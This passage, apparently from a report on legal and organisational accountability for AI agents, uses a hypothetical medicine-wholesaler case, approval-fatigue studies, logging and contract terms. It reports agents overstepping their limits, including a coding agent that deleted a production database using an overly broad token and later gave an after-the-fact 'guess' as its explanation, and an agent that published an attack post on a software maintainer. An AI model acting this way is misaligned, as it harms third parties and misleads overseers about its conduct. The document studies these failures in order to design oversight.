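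The complaints route is the cheapest of the five controls, though firms may not think of it as one. A call from clinic C about a missing delivery might have been the first outside sign of trouble. If customer service had been able to pass the call to someone who could reorder, D might have found the medicine before P was injured, though this depends on how long a new order takes to arrive.

D does not need ten people for this, because one manager can own several controls, as long as the head of purchasing doesn't own the controls that limit the purchasing target.

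### Where ownership breaks down

Firms often give an agent's controls to a committee, but a committee that meets monthly cannot stop an agent at two in the morning. A committee also recreates the problem of many hands inside a single firm, because each member can point out that the others also agreed to the decision. The committee can still set policy, as long as each control has one person responsible for it.

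Some firms name an owner who needs permission to act. Others, like D before its loss, give the stop switch to people who do not monitor stock levels. In the new register, the operations manager receives the complaints and holds the switch.

Controls that span the supplier and the deployer are harder to assign, because neither firm can give orders to the other's staff. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* analysed terms of service and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, so the user is responsible for the output however much the agent did alone. A supplier with such terms has little contractual reason to own a control on the customer's behalf, but the customer may wrongly assume that the supplier owns it.

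The customer may also be unable to investigate. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), observe that under EU law the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. D's register should therefore include tasks that only S can do, such as giving notice before a new version of the model goes live, with a named contact at S and someone at D who checks that the notices arrive. These tasks should also be in a contract, because the register alone does not bind S.

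If the register gives only a person's name, the control may lose its owner when that person leaves. If it gives only a job title, nobody may feel responsible for the control. Recording both is safer, as is making the handover of controls part of leaving the job, like returning a laptop. Agents can also outlast the people who started them. *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, mentions the risk of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. A firm that doesn't know which agents it has cannot name owners for their controls.

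### What official texts ask for

The most detailed official guidance of this kind is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and launched in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, stressed that humans are ultimately accountable. Version 1.5 of the framework followed in May, with an update in June. One of its four parts, "Make humans meaningfully accountable", begins with how to allocate responsibilities inside and outside the organisation.

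*Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, says the January version advised tying agents to a human user or department that authorises their actions. Organisations should define roles in their internal policies and agree with outside parties, such as model developers, how to divide risks and obligations. They should also give users enough information to hold the organisation accountable. Rajah & Tann Asia, another law firm, describes the goal as chains of accountability covering everyone who supplies or runs the agent, throughout its life.

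This advice is sensible, but letting a department supervise an agent could leave no single person responsible for it. A deployer that follows the advice should still name a person within the department.

Version 1.5 also recommends that organisations audit whether human oversight is effective. Latham & Watkins report that the suggested indicators include how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. An owner could use these figures to spot reviewers who have stopped paying attention, though a low override rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. The framework favours controls built into the system over instructions in a prompt, and safeguards that behave the same way every time for riskier actions.

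The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) listed "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents when it announced the guidance that six national agencies published in May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and monitor their agents continuously. Someone has to own that work. They also recommend considering alternatives for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. An organisation that drops a process does not need to supervise an agent doing it.

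Financial regulators are more specific about who is accountable. The Solicitors Journal reports that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has told banks that their boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". The city's securities regulator expects senior managers to oversee AI through development, approval and later monitoring. These rules identify the people a regulator will question first, but the journal points out that they do not determine who must pay compensation.

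The United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime goes further by assigning responsibilities to named people. Each senior manager at a bank, insurer or other regulated firm has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the manager, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. In its *AI Update* of April 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority applied this regime to AI rather than creating a separate post for it. A bank's AI purchasing agent would therefore fall under a manager who is already responsible for operations or risk.

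In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 under the regime. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and the move went badly wrong. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed and supervised its outsourcing properly. The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that an owner cannot simply accept a supplier's assurance that a system is ready.

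### The moral crumple zone

Abarca was a senior executive with staff and a budget. Many owners of an agent's controls will have neither, and this is the main objection to naming them. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone". A human operator who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

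A control register could make this worse, because the named owner is the easiest person to find after a loss. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) argues that naming one owner may shift blame onto the nearest employee, who signed off on a system they did not design, could not fully inspect and had little power to stop.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of how workers experience this. It draws on interviews of about 90 minutes each with 16 workers in the United States, held at their workplaces. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management roles or under management software. All had used an AI system in their daily work for at least three months.

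The doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves, but the bank staff had to tell customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Some refusals followed a bankruptcy caused by medical bills or a natural disaster, and experienced staff thought the software had failed to take the cause into account. They had few ways to record the circumstances or change the outcome. Lee and colleagues call such a worker the "explainer-of-record", and use "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the wider pattern in which workers answer for decisions that an AI system now makes.

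In the management interviews, people needed little explanation for following software that assigned shifts or recommended a decision, but they had to justify departing from it. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". An operations manager who uses the stop switch on D's agent would face the same problem. The disruption from a false alarm would be visible at once, but nobody would know what a justified stop had prevented. An owner with the authority to stop the agent may therefore be reluctant to use it, unless the firm has said in advance that it will not penalize a mistaken stop made in good faith.

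The study shows how an asymmetry can arise, but it gives little evidence of how common it is. The sample was small, and each AI role was studied in only one sector, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the job. Most of the systems supported or made one kind of decision, rather than planning and acting over many steps. Lee and colleagues did not study accidents or who was blamed for them. The workers had to explain decisions they could not change, which is a milder burden than answering for an injured patient.

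SmarterArticles reports that a field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić also found workers defending AI decisions they had not made. The study, published in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026, covered several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. When workers could not keep learning from the people they explained things to, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

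A paper in the journal *Digital Society* describes what looks like the opposite danger. According to SmarterArticles, it proposes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is lost across the steps of an agent's workflow. The framework is conceptual, so it can't show how often this happens, but it fits the wholesaler, where the record keeper only typed a number, finance only set a limit, and management only asked for savings. The two dangers can also follow one another. Responsibility is lost while the agent runs, and when a regulator or a newspaper asks for a name, the blame falls on whoever is closest.

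The case for naming people still has wide support among experts. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the Boston Consulting Group asked an international panel whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed and 17% disagreed. Amit Shah, who runs a software company, called the term "autonomous decision maker" a governance fiction that allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management was less convinced. She thought agents should not count as decision makers when the stakes are high, but that treating them as such might be fine elsewhere. These are invited experts' opinions on a strongly worded statement, and they do not show which kind of governance fails in practice.

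The article on the panel recommends naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers and the deploying firm, so that responsibility remains shared. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, because naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. Taken literally, the first recommendation is also impossible to follow well, because an agent may make thousands of decisions a day and the person named for all of them cannot have considered many. Naming an owner for each control is more realistic. D's chief pharmacist, for example, cannot judge every cancellation but can check whether the minimums are right.

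### Whether blame should follow power

One reply to Elish's objection is that blame should follow power and resources. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues supported part of this view. They wanted at least one human entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that someone always has a reason to prevent it. They counted individuals, companies and other legal entities as human entities, so the proposal does not require an employee to take the blame.

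In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, and the firm that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases. The user could have declined to let it spend money, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Each can blame the others, and Shavit and colleagues warned that the blame may fall on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the harm. They hoped that agreed best practices would show who had fallen short, but did not yet recommend a way to divide accountability.

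For the wholesaler, the power rule gives a better answer than looking for the person closest to the error. That person is the record keeper, who typed the zero. The record keeper could correct a figure but had no duty to compare it with sales and didn't know that an agent would rely on it. The typing error was also a small part of what went wrong. D's management chose the instruction and could have paid for a check of the list, so management should bear most of the blame.

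Power is harder to compare between firms. Model developer M may be by far the richest company in the chain, and it decides how the model behaves, but it could not see D's stock. Blaming M for the zero because it has the most resources would confuse being able to pay for the harm with being able to prevent it. M should answer for what it controls, such as whether the model questions an implausible minimum. Even this may be hard to enforce. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for model developers, so a rule that assigns more blame to more powerful firms may point to firms that the law does not easily reach.

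The rule could also reward people for giving up control. If only those who can act are to blame, a director might hand every control to junior staff, give them no budget and claim to have had no power over the result. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research by Vesa and Tienari arguing that organisations sometimes exploit a lack of accountability as a strategic resource. To prevent this, the rule should treat deciding how much time and authority the owners receive as a power to act. A director who makes that decision is then answerable for it, even if the decision is to give them none.

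With that addition, the reply mostly succeeds, but it does not excuse every junior employee. A pharmacist who had the time and authority to check the minimums but didn't should answer for it, and so should a clerk who noticed the zero and kept quiet when reporting it was easy and safe.

The register can help apply the rule if it also records what owners asked for. Suppose the chief pharmacist asks for two days a month to compare the minimums with sales, and management refuses. If the register contains the request and the refusal, responsibility for the unchecked entries moves to whoever refused. The refusal may have been reasonable, since no firm can pay for every check, but management would have to defend it. An owner should also be able to decline a control that comes without the means to run it, and the agent should not rely on that control until someone accepts it.

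## Setting approval points and keeping a usable record

An approval point makes an agent wait until a person agrees to a particular action. Like other controls, it needs an owner. Every use takes up an approver's attention, so a deployer has to choose which actions are worth that attention.

### Which actions need a person

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a proposal for how US injury law should treat agents, would require confirmation for actions that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve material sums or have legal consequences. In one of its cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Public statements should also require confirmation, because a correction rarely reaches everyone who read the original.

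The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. An agent that wrongly classifies a deletion as harmless will probably also fail to request approval for it.

Some actions should never reach an approver. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, then lets low-risk ones through, and sends only the rest to a person for approval. At wholesaler D, such a gate could stop the purchasing agent from editing the minimum-stock list and let it fetch forecasts without approval.

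A deployer can also make an action easier to undo. The coding agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, the car rental platform, in April 2026 did so through Railway, which hosted the database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume from the dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway staff told another customer the same in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April. The access token the agent found also carried the widest permissions Railway offered.

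Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and that PocketOS's founder complained that there had been no request for confirmation. Railway later restored the data from its own backups, and it now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too. A delay has an advantage over an approval point because nobody has to recognise the mistake beforehand, though someone still has to notice it in time. D could hold its agent's cancellations for a day before sending them to suppliers, but this would do little good if nobody looked at them.

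The other incident began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, closed a code change that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, as Willison (2026) noted at the time. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* includes messages in which the operator described telling the agent to blog often and answering its questions with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had not read the post before it appeared.

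An approval point would have shown the operator the draft before the agent posted it. That might not have stopped the post, since the operator left the agent running for six days afterwards. Approval does little to protect the people affected if the approver doesn't care about them.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao wants to make these boundaries part of the developer's duty of care, the level of caution the law expects. In the wholesaler's case, that duty would fall mostly on S, which built the agent. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, S would have to make the agent describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. The agent would also have to show its sources and uncertainty when giving advice, and check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controls the logging would have to keep records that reveal any tampering.

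Users could still choose to let the agent act alone. If that choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, it might shift some of the fault to them. It would not excuse a design that let the agent publish false accusations without further checks.

Yao argues that courts could apply this standard because they would only need to check whether certain features exist, without judging the quality of a model's output. To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the log:

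- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?

For the wholesaler, the answers to the first three questions are plainly yes. The fourth is harder because every cancellation affects a supplier and may have legal consequences, so on a literal reading S should have required confirmation for all of them. A court could limit the boundary to serious effects, but it would have to decide what counts as serious, and the standard would lose much of its simplicity.

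When D allowed the agent to cancel orders of up to €50,000, it accepted a financial risk, but it could not have learned from a spending limit that it was also accepting a risk of shortages. So although the permission looks like a choice to let the agent act alone, D could reasonably argue that this choice was neither informed nor specific enough to cover shortages.

A court can more easily verify that a confirmation step exists than tell whether it protects anyone. Yao concedes that users may get used to confirming, and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. The duty to keep records seems ready for courts to use, but the duty to seek confirmation probably needs thresholds for each industry, which a judge would otherwise have to set after the loss.

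### What approval would cost the wholesaler

Suppose D's agent makes 400 order changes a week and a buyer needs three minutes to review each. Reviewing all of them would take 20 hours a week, half of a full-time job. If the buyer reviews only the 12 changes that cancel an order for a medicine with a single supplier, that takes 36 minutes.

The narrow rule would have sent the harmful cancellation to a person if the medicine had only one supplier. The buyer would also have needed to see recent sales and the next delivery date, as well as the recorded minimum.

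The rule fails if the agent cancels both orders for a medicine with two suppliers, or cuts an order by 95% instead of cancelling it. It also fails if the second supplier has nothing to sell. And it relies on D's list of suppliers, which could be as wrong as the list of minimums.

D could instead review any change that would leave too little stock to meet expected demand before the next delivery. This covers double cancellations and drastic cuts, but it depends on the demand forecast being right. A random sample would help with problems that no rule anticipates. Checking 20 of the other 388 changes takes another hour a week and gives each about a 5% chance of being reviewed. The sample would probably miss a single bad order, but it can reveal a mistake the agent makes repeatedly.

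### Why people approve what they should refuse

The 20-hour rule might not be much safer than the 36-minute one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention.

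In a better test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At three minutes per request, D's buyer would reach the fiftieth after two and a half hours.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer. Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

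Independent studies also find careless approval. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. A third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not explain what the command would do.

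Fewer approval requests do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group's rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action individually. Its members had mostly chosen "ask" and then approved the requests, so a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules.

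The contents of the request seem to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

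Eighty volunteers each made 12 such decisions. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. A third group saw the same facts with a short statement of what the steps added up to, and approved 24.2%. The difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance, but the improvement over the ordinary prompt is large. The better-informed volunteers took about twice as long to decide and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

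D's prompt should therefore give the buyer a reason to hesitate by stating the consequence, such as "This leaves no delivery due for a medicine that customers bought last week," instead of just "Cancel this order?"

D could also ask someone to approve the agent's whole plan, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as an alternative to step-by-step approval. Someone reviewing a plan to cancel 40 standing orders would have seen the total, which was hidden when the limit applied only to each order. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

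Another option is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can act freely. Anthropic says this cut permission requests in its coding agent by 84%. A sandbox would not help D much, because a cancellation has to reach a real supplier. D may also have to build its own approval rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only a stream of requests or an automated reviewer that users barely control.

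### A record that could settle a dispute

The attack on Shambaugh shows how a poor record limits an investigation. The operator had switched between models from several providers. The agent could edit the file of plain-English instructions that set its personality, and the operator did not know when lines such as "Don't stand down" had been added. Shambaugh's only log of the agent's activity covered what it did on the code-hosting site GitHub. In The Shamblog he could therefore only give odds: 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. A dated history of the file and the operator's messages would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

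For the wholesaler, a useful record of the harmful cancellation would look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | D's purchasing agent, under its own credentials | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Instruction received | Cut stock costs by 15% without going below any recorded minimum | What D asked for |
| Authority relied on | Permission to cancel orders of up to €50,000, and who granted it | Whether D allowed the action |
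| Tool calls | Read the minimum-stock list; requested a forecast; cancelled the order | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Results | **Minimum: 0**; the forecast; supplier's system accepted the cancellation | What information the agent had |
| Handoff | None to another agent | Whether information got lost on the way |
| Approver | None required | Whether a person could have stopped it |
| Versions | M's model, S's prompt, T's forecasting tool | Whether anyone can repeat the run |

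An investigator would start with the shortage and find the cancellation that caused it. The results just before the cancellation include a minimum of zero, which a comparison with sales shows is wrong. The agent's log doesn't record who typed the zero, so D needs a history of changes to the minimum-stock list. It should keep one for every list that its agent treats as a limit.

The log must also contain the value the agent read. If it only links to the current list, the zero will no longer be visible once someone corrects it.

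Software outside the agent should write the log. The recorder that Hossain and colleagues built captures the agent's tool calls directly and never relies on the agent's description of them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Agents sometimes get past safeguards, so these precautions are worth taking even with a well-behaved agent.

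Each agent also needs its own identity. If five agents share one password, even a complete log will not show which of them cancelled an order.

The Directorate warns that agent logs are often huge, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the important entries hard to find. D could therefore keep a short record like the one above for each order change, with a link to the full log.

### What a log cannot prove

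The log shows that the agent read a zero and then cancelled the order. It does not prove that the agent would have kept the order if the minimum had been correct. To test this, an investigator could repeat the run with the correct minimum, preferably many times, since runs vary. The test requires the same versions of the model, the prompt and the data, and M may have withdrawn the model by then.

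A log is also weak evidence of what people were thinking. An approval entry proves only that someone clicked a button. If the buyer approved 30 requests in a minute, the timestamps suggest that nobody read them, but a three-minute gap could mean that the buyer was considering the request or doing something else.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but this text should not be treated as testimony. After the PocketOS deletion, the founder confronted the agent, which replied that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Leib quotes the reply at length. The model produced this apparent confession in answer to an accusation, after the outcome was known. A different model that had no part in the deletion could have written much the same explanation from the same transcript.

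Reasoning written before an action is better evidence, because the outcome can't have influenced it, but it may still leave out the real cause. The model produces both the text and the action, and nothing guarantees that the text mentions everything that affected the action. D's agent might write that it cancelled an order because stock was above the minimum, when the size of the saving had mattered much more.

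Yao includes reasoning steps in the log, but accepts that research on the inner workings of models is not yet reliable enough for courts to depend on. Investigators should treat written reasoning as claims to check. If the agent wrote that it had looked up the minimum, the tool calls will show whether it did. Practitioners already seem wary. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% consulted reasoning traces or logs to review an agent's work, and 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

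### Shared standards and explicit provenance

When several firms supply parts of a system, each may keep a good log that is hard to match with the others' logs. In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff between agents. The record would show which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced.

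Some of the groundwork exists. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, with agent identity among its priorities. NIST also published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents. OpenTelemetry, which develops common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls. As Srinivasan observes, the law does not yet require firms to use this infrastructure. A shared format would help D match its log with those of S and T, but someone would still have to decide to record the minimum stock.

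Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records that support a calculation of responsibility. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of harm in the actual run, minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions had been removed or neutralised:

κ = Pr(harm | actual run) − Pr(harm | run without the party's decisions)

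The record must also show what each party knew or should have known. A party bears responsibility in proportion to its causal contribution, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Institutions, such as those responsible for standards and monitoring, bear any remaining responsibility.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a shortage in repeated runs was 90% as things stood, 10% with the correct minimum, and 30% with a confirmation step built by S. D's contribution is then 80 percentage points and S's is 60, which add up to more than 100. Someone has to scale them down, and the formula does not determine how much to leave for institutions. The yes-or-no test of foreseeability matters even more, because S's share drops to zero if it could not have foreseen a shortage. Whether S could have foreseen one is the hardest legal question, and it remains a matter of judgement.

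Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the causal contribution directly. In early experiments on four sets of test tasks, their monitors used the first part of a run to predict, much better than chance, whether it would fail. One warning sign was an agent clicking repeatedly without typing. Such predictions could help people intervene early, but they don't establish who caused the failure. D's agent also reached its target, so a monitor trained to recognise failed tasks might not have flagged the run.

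Such records cost money, and Hu and colleagues accept that the burden could favour large firms. They argue that a lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of records does. That may be true of the industry, but small deployers still have to pay for the records. For most firms, the eight fields in the wholesaler's record are a more realistic place to start.

### Keeping records and deleting them

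A claim may arrive years after the harm, so firms have a reason to keep logs for a long time. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets them keep personal data only for as long as their purposes require. Although its right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, this does not justify keeping everything indefinitely in case somebody sues.

Firms can reduce the conflict by separating the two kinds of information. A purchasing log needs the medicine, the order and the minimum, but rarely a patient's name. D could keep the short record of each order change for several years and delete the full text of customers' emails much sooner. It should write down the retention periods beforehand, so that deleting the emails doesn't look like an attempt to hide something.

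Once harm occurs, D should suspend routine deletion of relevant records. It should copy the logs, the prompt, the permissions, the agent's memory and the minimum-stock list, and then correct the zero at once, because other patients may need the medicine. It should also ask M, S and T in writing to preserve their records, because a court may later order them to disclose evidence they no longer have. Shambaugh similarly asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account.

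Firms that expect to be sued often control the best evidence against themselves. Yao therefore proposes that when logs are missing or selective, courts should be able to presume that complete logs would have hurt the party in charge of them, or require that party to prove its case. The rule gives firms a strong reason to keep good records, but it could be harsh on a firm that deleted a log on schedule before anyone knew of the harm. A court should ask when the firm learned of the problem and what it deleted after that. D should therefore record the time of the first complaint, which may also be when the deadline for any required incident report starts to run.

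## Sharing the loss in advance by contract and insurance

Firms that build or use an agent can agree before it runs who will bear a loss. A contract divides the loss among the firms that sign it, and insurance moves part of the loss to an insurer in return for a premium. Both require someone to describe the loss in advance, which is difficult when the agent may cause harm while meeting its specification.

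### What agent providers promise

Providers' published terms put most of the risk on the user. In the section of its *Service terms* (2026) that covers Dots (its personal agents) and similar features, OpenAI tells users, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also set limits and review what the agent does. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to published terms, recorded these duties as new on 30 September 2026. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users accept responsibility for whatever Claude does for them and acknowledge that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended."

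Providers also restrict what customers may do, and an agent can put its user in breach of these restrictions. Anthropic prohibits consumers from using Claude's actions to gain unauthorised access to any system. If those terms governed Andrew's account in the gym case, the agent may have put him in breach when it cancelled a stranger's place. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating patients. Buying medicines for a wholesaler is neither, so D would probably stay within the permitted uses but would still have to comply with the law on supplying medicines.

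A user who wants to reverse a transaction gets little help from the AI provider. OpenAI tells users to monitor their accounts and raise errors promptly with the bank or payment provider. A right to reverse is more useful when the counterparty grants it. D could ask its suppliers to agree to reinstate any order within 24 hours of a cancellation, so that nobody has to argue about whether the agent's cancellation was binding.

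Business customers get different terms, which usually include an indemnity. This is a promise to cover what another party has to pay to outsiders. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. The last column shows what would follow if M had supplied its model to S on similar terms.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Effect for S |
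|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None that outputs are accurate or free of errors | The service will materially match its documentation | No breach, because the model met its specification |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | No help with C's costs or P's injury |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about the customer's data, or uses that break certain rules | Claims about the customer's data or applications, or uses that break the agreement | S may have to pay if P sues M |
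| Cap on liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | S recovers little from M |

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows the same 12-month cap in the version dated 1 January 2026.

OpenAI's warranty protects customers if the software malfunctions, but not if it works as documented and still causes a loss. A firm worried about that kind of loss needs a different promise.

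The indemnities could cost S more than the cap saves it. The model received D's minimum-stock list, including the incorrect zero, as input, so if P sued M, M could argue that the claim related to the customer's data and ask S to pay. Neither provider applies its cap to indemnities, so M might owe S at most a year's fees while S owed M the whole of P's €820,000. An arbitrator might read the clause more narrowly. Anthropic also gives up its indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from its own breach of contract or violation of law.

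Liability caps are defensible because a supplier that earns €60,000 a year from a customer cannot promise to cover a €1 million loss without charging much more. But some caps are very low. Anthropic limits its liability to consumers to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. Business customers have less protection when they test unfinished features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for these features to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepts no liability for them.

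### Dividing the wholesaler's loss

Suppose D pays S €60,000 a year and their contract limits S's liability to one year's fees. D owes clinic C the full €180,000 that C spent on emergency supply. If S is liable to D and pays the maximum €60,000, D must bear the remaining €120,000.

D may recover less than €60,000, because a cap is only a maximum. If S promised only that the agent would match its documentation, S has broken no promise and D may have to bear all €180,000. Even if S broke a promise, the contract may exclude the type of loss. Anthropic's business terms, for example, exclude indirect losses and the cost of obtaining substitute goods. If S had copied that clause, it would argue that the clause excludes the cost of C's emergency supply.

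Patient P has signed none of these contracts, so they cannot reduce what P is entitled to, but the contract between D and S can affect which firm ends up paying. If P sued D and recovered the full €820,000, D would owe €1 million in total and could pass on at most €60,000 to S under the cap. If P instead sued S directly and won, S would have to pay €820,000, more than 13 years of D's fees. S could then try to recover that money from D if D had given it an indemnity.

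When negotiating the contract, D could have asked S to promise that the agent would never cancel a medicine's last expected delivery without confirmation, and to accept a higher cap on its liability for injuries. S might reasonably have replied that it cannot see whether D's records are right. They could have split the risk by making S responsible for whether the confirmation step works and D responsible for the stock data and the instruction. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises businesses to make sure their contracts with AI providers cover unexpected behaviour as well as known risks.

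### Why contracts cannot settle everything

The rule that protects P is called privity, which means that a contract generally creates rights and duties only for its parties. Privity can also work against P, who generally cannot enforce a promise that S made to D. If S had promised a confirmation step and then left it out, D could sue for breach of contract, but P would need another legal ground to sue.

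A person who wants to use an agent must usually accept the standard terms, and a small firm has little more bargaining power. In a discussion paper summarised by Hogan Lovells, IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the framework on agents, argues that without intervention every firm in the chain will rely on disclaimers and the burden will ultimately fall on end users. IMDA wants further study of remedies such as faster dispute resolution and a lighter burden of proof for claimants.

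Existing law limits some disclaimers. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot use a contract term to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and many other exclusions between businesses must be reasonable. Under EU law, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers. Anthropic acknowledges in its consumer terms that some of its disclaimers may not apply everywhere. D would get less protection than a consumer, and a court might well find a €60,000 cap between two firms reasonable.

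### Should a warning excuse the party that gave it?

Warning users that an agent may behave unpredictably does not make it safer, although it lets the provider point out after a loss that the users knew the risk. M and S can change how the agent behaves, while D can mostly change only its data, instructions and permissions. If a warning in the terms were enough to excuse M and S, they would have less reason to improve the agent. The warning also shows that M and S expected some kind of trouble.

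However, a supplier cannot know every customer's circumstances, and disclosing risks lets customers take precautions that suit their own. IMDA's paper suggests that developers should handle general risks and deployers the risks of their particular use, and that standard disclosures would help both. Suppliers would probably disclose less if their warnings could only count against them.

How much a warning should count depends on whether anyone could have acted on it. Telling D that an agent may not operate as intended gives D nothing specific to check, because that is true of every agent. If S had told D that the agent accepts every recorded minimum as correct and never compares it with sales, D could have checked the list before the run. A disclosure like this should count in S's favour, although S should still answer for some of the loss if it could easily have added the comparison. Even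 a specific warning to D would have helped P only if D acted on it.

### Exclusions in ordinary insurance

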